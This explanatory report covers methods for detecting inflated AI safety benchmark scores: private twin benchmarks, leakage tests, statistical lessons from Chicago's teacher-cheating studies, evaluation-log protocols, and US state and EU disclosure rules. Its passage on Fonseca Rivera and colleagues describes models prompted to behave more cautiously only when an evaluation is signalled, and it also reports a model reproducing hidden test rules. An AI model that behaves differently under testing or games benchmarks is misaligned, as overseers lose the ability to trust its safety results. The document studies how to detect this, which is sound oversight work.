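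Format matters because several benchmarks may share a scorer. If one AI judge marks the whole suite, a model whose style pleases that judge will have positive residuals on every benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apologetic opening alone can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. Desai and colleagues addressed the problem by estimating the effects of shared format and shared concept together. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's design allows a more direct check because they gave the same answers to several scorers. If a joint excess disappears under a different scorer, it reflects the original judge more than the model.

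### Private twins

A *private twin* is a new version of a benchmark with items the developer has never seen. It measures almost exactly what the public version does, so it is a better basis for comparison than general ability. A model that has become safer should do well on both versions, so a real improvement doesn't cause a false alarm.

The twin may be harder than the original, however, and then even an honest model's score will drop. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, corrected for this with a set of reference models:

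1. Choose a reference benchmark. It can be a rephrased version of the public one, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task.
2. Run the reference models on both benchmarks, and fit a smooth curve that converts a reference score into an expected public score.
3. Run the suspect model on both, and subtract its expected public score from its actual one.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the reference models and the test items to obtain a p-value.

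In their illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark, so its expected score on the public one is 37 percent. Its actual public score is 72 percent, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained on test material. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so they could use the other half to measure the true inflation. With new items as the reference, the test caught 98 percent of the models. With rephrased items, it caught 89 percent of those trained on the original wording. A lower rate is expected with rephrased items because some of what a model memorises also helps with them, which leaves λ higher.

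The method tests one benchmark at a time, but the results sometimes formed a pattern across several. Yi-34b's scores were inflated by an estimated 6 points or so on each of two benchmarks and about 4 points on a third, where the p-value was 6 percent. The three highest-ranked models of their size on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard each scored more than 10 points too high on three benchmarks, compared with different benchmarks for the same tasks. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this without any training on the test. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and developers often merged existing models and chose the settings that scored best.

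An auditor could turn this into a joint test by averaging the gaps over the whole suite. Suppose there are five benchmarks with 400 items each, each twin matches its benchmark in size and difficulty, and the model's safe-answer rate is about 80 percent. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, so each gap has a standard error of 2.8 points. A gap of 3 points on a single benchmark has a t-statistic of 1.1, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. If all five gaps are 3 points, their average has a standard error of 1.26 points and a t-statistic of 2.4, which is significant at that level.

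With these numbers, the joint test detects an average gap of 3.5 points about four times out of five. If tuning had raised every public score by 8 points, a gap that large would require that at most 56 percent of the gain carried over to the twins. Training on similar tasks may well carry over more than that. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest using a more distant reference benchmark, but that brings back false positives. When they compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with another mathematics benchmark, the score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 appeared inflated by 39 points. They suspected an innocent reason. Phi-2's training emphasised reasoning, and models could write out their steps on GSM8K but had to give an immediate multiple-choice answer on the other benchmark.

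The reference models are another weakness. If they have all trained on the public benchmark too, their inflation is built into the curve, and the suspect model looks clean. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed one, Mistral-7b-v0.1. They also argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That is less reassuring for safety, where the pass mark is absolute. If every developer inflates its scores by 8 points, no model stands out and unsafe models can pass.

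### Recent comparisons of public and private scores

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, has a public part and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, the ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public part. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the public items, but it doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, which would help equally with both parts.

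*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared groups of benchmarks instead of twins. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measured how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The post suggests that developers of open models had failed to filter out all the benchmark data or had trained towards the tests.

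The two groups differ in more than secrecy, though. All three benchmarks that the post classed as reasoning were private, so a real weakness in reasoning would produce part of the gap. To protect private items, some evaluators also ran open models through outside providers, whose faulty set-ups may have lowered the scores. Some private sets were not fully private either. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could make closed models look further ahead than they were.

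*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) came closer to a true twin. It repeated a comparison by Lo and Lo between 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 percent. Without reference models, we can't tell how much of these drops occurred because the altered tasks were harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, so most of the decline could be common to all models.

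The paper's other experiment, which did not need a twin, gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval this way, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong.

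| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted averages do not estimate true ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score, which fell from 100 to below 4, surely understates its programming skill. To avoid false matches, the paper required the full question, any options and the reference answer to match. Even so, all four models appeared to reproduce 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande. That benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce the second by altering the first, and a match may not be a leak.

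Gaps can also come from luck. If a developer runs each benchmark three times and publishes the best result, and chance errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the published scores are 3.4 points too high on average. A twin would reveal this, so it can detect hidden retests as well as tuning. But an auditor who checks only the models with the highest scores also selects for luck, and will find that honestly reported scores drop too. The remedy is to include some models chosen at random, as researchers once did with school classes in Chicago.

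### Two signs of cheating at once

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers or otherwise helped them cheat. They had the answers of every pupil in Chicago's public schools who took a standard test in reading and mathematics, covering more than 40,000 classes over several years. They measured two signs of cheating and asked how often both were extreme in the same class, a method that doesn't depend on a jump at a pass mark.

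One sign was a large rise in scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since knowledge that pupils never had can't last. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes by their gain in each year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. It combined four measures: an unlikely block of identical answers, high overall similarity between pupils' answers, similarity that was much higher on some questions than on others, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

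If the two signs were independent, 0.25 percent of classes (5 percent of 5 percent) would be in the top 5 percent on both. The actual share on a given test was just over 1 percent. But the expected share is sensitive to correlation between the signs, as it is for joint passes. If the signs were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the expected share would be 0.7 percent without any cheating.

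Jacob and Levitt used the data to estimate how large score swings and suspicious answers would be related if nobody cheated. They measured how often large score swings occurred between the 50th and 75th percentiles of suspicious answers, where few classes should have cheated. They then projected this relationship into the top of the range, assuming that the correlation between the two signs would stay constant there without cheating. Large score swings were much more common than projected among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, they estimated that between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cut-offs.

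The estimate relies on there being no cheating in most classes. If every teacher had cheated a little, the middle of the distribution would have included classes with cheating, and their behaviour would have been used as the baseline for normal.

Jacob and Levitt tested the main innocent explanations. They assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random to see whether the method produced an excess by itself, and the estimated rate of cheating was slightly below zero. They simulated a very good teacher by changing wrong answers to right ones, mostly on the easier questions, and letting part of the gain last into the next year. When half the class improved by six questions, the method flagged the teacher only 2 percent of the time. They also considered whether similar answers could come from a teacher spending months on fractions, much as a developer might train on similar tasks. The questions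 with the most similar answers in suspect classes were no more likely to test the same skill than those in other classes.

The method was much worse at detecting moderate cheating. In simulations where a teacher corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4 percent of cases. Cheating on several tests at once was easier to recognise. A class that appeared to cheat on all three other tests was more than 50 times as likely to be flagged on the fourth as a class that appeared to cheat on none of them.

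### The retest in Chicago

In 2002, the head of Chicago's schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a supervised retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). A few weeks after the original test, officials retested 117 classes with a different version and kept the answer sheets away from the teachers. The table shows the reading results, in units of which a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

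| Classes | Large gain in scores | Suspicious answers | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheats | Yes | Yes | −16.2 |
| Suspected of hiding poor teaching | No | Yes | −8.8 |
| Good teachers | Yes | No | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | No | No | −2.3 |

The two control groups make this convincing. The random classes lost only 2.3 points, which suggests that pupils didn't try much less hard on the retest, even though they knew it didn't count. The good teachers' classes kept their gains, which suggests that unusually high scores don't simply fall back on a retest. In mathematics the contrast was smaller, with a loss of 10.7 points in the classes where cheating was most likely and 3.3 in the good teachers' classes. School officials opened investigations into 29 classes.

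The retest also showed that the best predictor of a fall in scores was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers were a poor predictor, even though they look the most incriminating.

### Two signs in AI models

A similar test for AI models could combine the gap between public and private scores with the pattern of answers to individual items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found two such signs in Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The model lost 15.8 points on the altered programming tasks, and on 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark it stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on one task. This is suggestive, but the paper measured both signs in only one model, and Jacob and Levitt's method needs thousands of cases to show how often honest cases are extreme on both. The signs must also come from different scorers,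 because a faulty judge that affects both will make honest models look suspicious on both.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic very close to Chicago's best predictor. It measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its overall ability and the difficulty of each item. They ran models on HarmBench with an instruction saying that an evaluation was under way and that the model should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The statistic detected at least 80 percent of these selective cases at a cutoff that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models.

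When a model was more cautious on every item, its answers resembled those of a model that was simply stricter, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could no longer detect the added caution from the pattern of answers. They had to compare the result with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability.

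## The records and access a joint test would need

An auditor who has only published scores must infer retests, discarded candidates and tuning from patterns in the data, which usually fit an innocent explanation too. With the developer's records, the auditor could count the retests and discarded candidates, but detecting tuning would still require an outside measurement. The protocol below is a proposal, and none of the laws or guidelines discussed later requires all of it.

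### Before testing

The developer writes an evaluation plan before the first run. It contains:

- a numerical threshold for each benchmark and the rule for combining them, which together define the joint boundary
- the scoring settings, including the judge and its instructions, the software that runs the tests, and the treatment of refusals and empty answers
- the number of runs per candidate and the method of turning several runs into one score
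- the technical faults that make a run invalid, described so that nobody has to look at the score to recognise one
- the definition of a candidate.

A workable definition of a candidate is one set of model weights with one system prompt, one set of safeguards and one set of tools. If the developer changes any of these, they log a new candidate and record which one it came from. Developers then can't use a different version for each benchmark without leaving a record. The auditor can also use the links between candidates to see which results are related, which matters for calculating standard errors.

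To prove the date of the plan, the developer can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of it. This is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The developer can then keep the plan private, and the auditor can still check later that it is the original.

### During testing

The log has one entry for every run, including failures, retests and runs that the developer stopped early. Each entry gives the time, the candidate's hash, the random seed, the model's answer to every item and the score for each answer. If every entry also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can delete an entry later without breaking the chain of hashes.

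| Record | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped plan | Whether the developer moved a threshold or changed the scorer after seeing results |
| First attempt of every candidate | How many passes depended on a retest |
| Discarded candidates | How many candidates the developer chose from |
| Hash of each candidate | Whether a repeat used the same model or a repaired one |
| Item-level answers and seeds | Whether a rerun gives the same scores, and whether another scorer would change them |
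| Results on withheld benchmarks | How much of an improvement carries over to items the developer has never seen |

The number of discarded candidates shows how much chance may have raised a published score. If chance errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 equally safe candidates scores 3.7 points too high on average.

The hashes distinguish repairs from plain reruns, which density tests can't do. A repair changes the model's hash, while a plain rerun leaves it the same. The auditor still has to check that the repair made the model safer and didn't merely improve its scores.

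Item-level answers are also useful in ordinary statistics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this measured the uncertainty of the results more precisely than current techniques do. Statistical models of this kind can separate an item's difficulty from an AI model's ability, but only with a result for each item.

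### Counting retests in a complete log

Suppose a developer tests 40 candidates on a safety suite. Ten pass every benchmark on the first attempt. The developer tests the other 30 again, and six of them pass.

| Result | First attempts | Final results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, close to the joint boundary | 5 | 8 |
| Fail, close to the joint boundary | 5 | 4 |
| Pass, further away | 5 | 8 |
| Fail, further away | 25 | 20 |
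| Total passes | 10 | 16 |

An auditor who had only the final results could run a sign test on the 12 candidates close to the boundary. Eight of them pass, which gives a p-value of 0.39, so the test would not detect manipulation. The log lists 30 retests, which produced six of the 16 passes, so an auditor who had it would not need a test.

The hashes let the auditor separate unchanged candidates from changed ones. Suppose four of those six were unchanged and two had been repaired. The four may have passed by luck, and the auditor can apply whatever rule the plan contains for repeated runs. If the rule is to average them, a candidate that scores 77 and then 81 averages 79 and still fails a pass mark of 80. For the two repaired candidates, the auditor needs results on withheld benchmarks.

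An inference from densities is useful only if the log is missing or the auditor doubts that it is complete. First attempts should then be balanced at the joint boundary, even if the developer keeps producing new candidates and stops at the first pass. If each candidate has an even chance of passing, each series contains one pass and, on average, one failure. An imbalance appears only when the developer deletes the failures.

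With 40 candidates, ten of them close to the boundary, a balance test is too weak to reveal much. The auditor would learn more by comparing the log with the records of the servers that ran the model. Running a suite of 2,000 items sends at least 2,000 requests to those servers, and the auditor can search for them.

### After testing

The auditor then carries out five steps:

1. Run a joint density test on the first attempts.
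2. Run the same test on the final results.
3. Compare the two, and check any difference against the retests in the log.
4. Repeat the tests at false thresholds, where passing brought no benefit.
5. Run the submitted model on withheld benchmarks.

The first three steps have four possible outcomes.

| First attempts | Final results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | No large effect of retesting or deletion, if there are enough cases |
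| Balanced | Unbalanced | Retests, repairs or selection, which the log should list |
| Unbalanced | Unbalanced | Deleted failures, trial runs outside the log, or a distribution that misleads the test |
| Unbalanced | Balanced | Changes that offset each other, or errors in the log |

False thresholds, also called placebo thresholds, help auditors recognise a misleading distribution. The auditor moves all the pass marks up or down by the same amount and repeats the test. The false boundary has the same corners as the real one, so an imbalance caused by corners or steep slopes should appear there too. Cases used in this test must all lie on one side of the real boundary, or a real jump could contaminate the result.

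If m of K placebo tests give results at least as extreme as the real test's, the p-value is (m + 1)/(K + 1). The auditor therefore needs at least 19 placebo tests to reach the 5 percent level, and the tests should use mostly different cases. One developer's log will rarely contain enough candidates for that, but a log pooled across the industry might.

In the last step, the auditor compares public and withheld scores the same way as with private twins. The hash should show that the tested model is the one the developer will release, because outside testers have sometimes received an earlier version.

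### What the state laws require

Li and colleagues note that companies rarely share their internal safety evaluations or let outsiders scrutinise them. Three American states now require some disclosure from large frontier developers. New York and Illinois define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In California, SB 53 requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that releases a new model must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, according to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal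 use of its models. It may redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the redacted information for five years.

The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. An earlier Assembly analysis described amendments on third-party assessments, but the section as enacted requires no audit.

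The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same disclosure rules. Developers send the internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does not require audits either, though another State Senate bill would add an annual report by a third-party verifier.

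Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of these developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), annual audits begin on January 1, 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer and the auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

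None of the three laws mentions failed runs or discarded candidates. Developers don't have to publish results until they deploy a model, and in New York and Illinois, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A model that fails its tests and never leaves the company can appear in the internal-use summaries, but only if the company uses it and assesses the catastrophic risk of doing so. A candidate that the company tests and abandons doesn't appear in any required document.

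All three laws could indirectly require these records, because developers must comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to keeping a complete log of evaluation runs, it would have to do so, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor would have to check the log. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing a pass while hiding nine failures might count as misleading, but the laws make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could argue that the failures were only trial runs.

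### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the necessary records. It is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's power to demand information and access to models was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

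Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the code gives the EU's AI Office, before or at a model's release, a report containing "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of the model. The report must explain how the company scored the evaluations and how the scores differ between versions of the model. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

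A failed run of the released model probably falls under "all results", but it is less clear whether the results of a discarded candidate do. The code's definition of a model can cover several versions, especially the most advanced ones, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. An abandoned candidate may be none of these, and the company makes the first judgement about which results are relevant.

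The AI Office can also ask for records that aren't in the report. Companies must document the results of evaluations they conduct under the code, including lighter tests during development, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. These records could reveal a retest or a discarded candidate. Companies must keep the evaluation records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but that period never starts if the model isn't put on the market.

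The minimum for item-level answers is five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like but too few to check its score. If 10 percent of a model's answers are harmful, a random sample of five will contain no harmful answers 59 percent of the time. An auditor needs 29 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. This limit is less serious because the AI Office may request a larger sample.

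The code also requires a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Final results could therefore be unbalanced at the joint boundary even if every company followed the code, which is another reason to test first attempts separately.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the most detailed required report | Public | Public | Independent auditor | AI Office |
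| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Failed runs of a released model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably included if relevant |
| Discarded candidates | Only through internal use | Only through internal use | Only through internal use | Unclear |

### NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations

Technical guidance could fill in the details that the laws omit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft called AI 800-2 on January 30 and invited comments until March 31. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results.

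NIST calls these practices preliminary and voluntary, so they don't prevent a developer from reporting only its best run. The draft also covers only automated benchmarks, but many decisions about frontier models depend on other evidence, such as expert judgement and red-teaming.

NIST's guidance could still gain some legal force through the state laws, which require every framework to describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards and industry best practices. If the guidance called for a complete record of runs, a developer would have to consider that recommendation when writing its framework but could decide not to follow it.

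### Cost and trade secrets

Keeping every answer from an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark is cheap. If a suite has 2,000 items and each answer is 1,500 words long, one run takes up about 20 megabytes, and a thousand runs take up 20 gigabytes. Records of AI agents at work can be a hundred times longer, but a thousand runs would still fit on one hard drive.

Most of the cost is expert time and rerunning the model. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. But few companies would have to pay for this. The lead drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and the code lets smaller companies report in less detail.

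Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a list of discarded candidates reveals what a company tried and how quickly it works. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the company's premises. A joint test also needs less access than a full inspection. For the density tests and the count of retests, the auditor needs the scores, the order of the runs and the hashes, but not the weights or the training data.

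Under this solution, the public can't check the auditor's work. Illinois exempts the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests, and the published report may contain redactions. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, whose competence was disputed. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes state senator John Curran, who saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Lawmakers then added rules on who may conduct audits, but the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Counting retests in a log takes much less judgement than deciding whether a company manages catastrophic risk well.

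### Leaked test items

Withheld benchmarks lose their value if the developer sees the items. A benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. Even a secret test reaches the developer's computers if the model runs there.

The EU code forbids companies to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluators' express permission. An auditor who doubts that a company will comply could run the model on separate computers, if the company agrees to hand over the weights under strict security. Reporting only the overall result to the developer also helps keep the test items secret, because detailed scores reveal something about them. The auditor will have to replace items regularly in any case, so a withheld benchmark is a recurring expense.

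Governments have begun to pay for such tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST programme evaluates models on blind test data that they haven't been exposed to. It starts with models that process both images and text, so it isn't yet a safety suite for frontier models. It does show that a public agency can run benchmarks with withheld test data.

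### What counts as a run

The hardest objection to answer is that developers can decide what enters the log. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and a pass mark of 80 percent, and each of a model's answers has a 78 percent chance of being safe. The model passes about 18 percent of the time. Now suppose the developer checks the score after 200 items, stops the run if it is below 80 percent, and logs only completed runs. About 47 percent of the logged runs are then passes, even though every entry is accurate and the developer has deleted nothing.

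A strict definition of a run prevents this. A run begins as soon as the model answers any item from the official suite, and it stays in the log even if the developer stops it after ten items. Companies might then test less because they fear putting failures on record. The plan can reduce that fear by allowing a number of repeats that the developer fixes in advance, and by not treating a failure as misconduct.

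Developers could still practise on their own imitation of the suite, outside the log, and start an official run only when they expect to pass. The auditor can't detect this by counting runs, and banning it would be undesirable because developers need to test their models while they improve them. The auditor has to rely on the withheld benchmarks, as with any other tuning.
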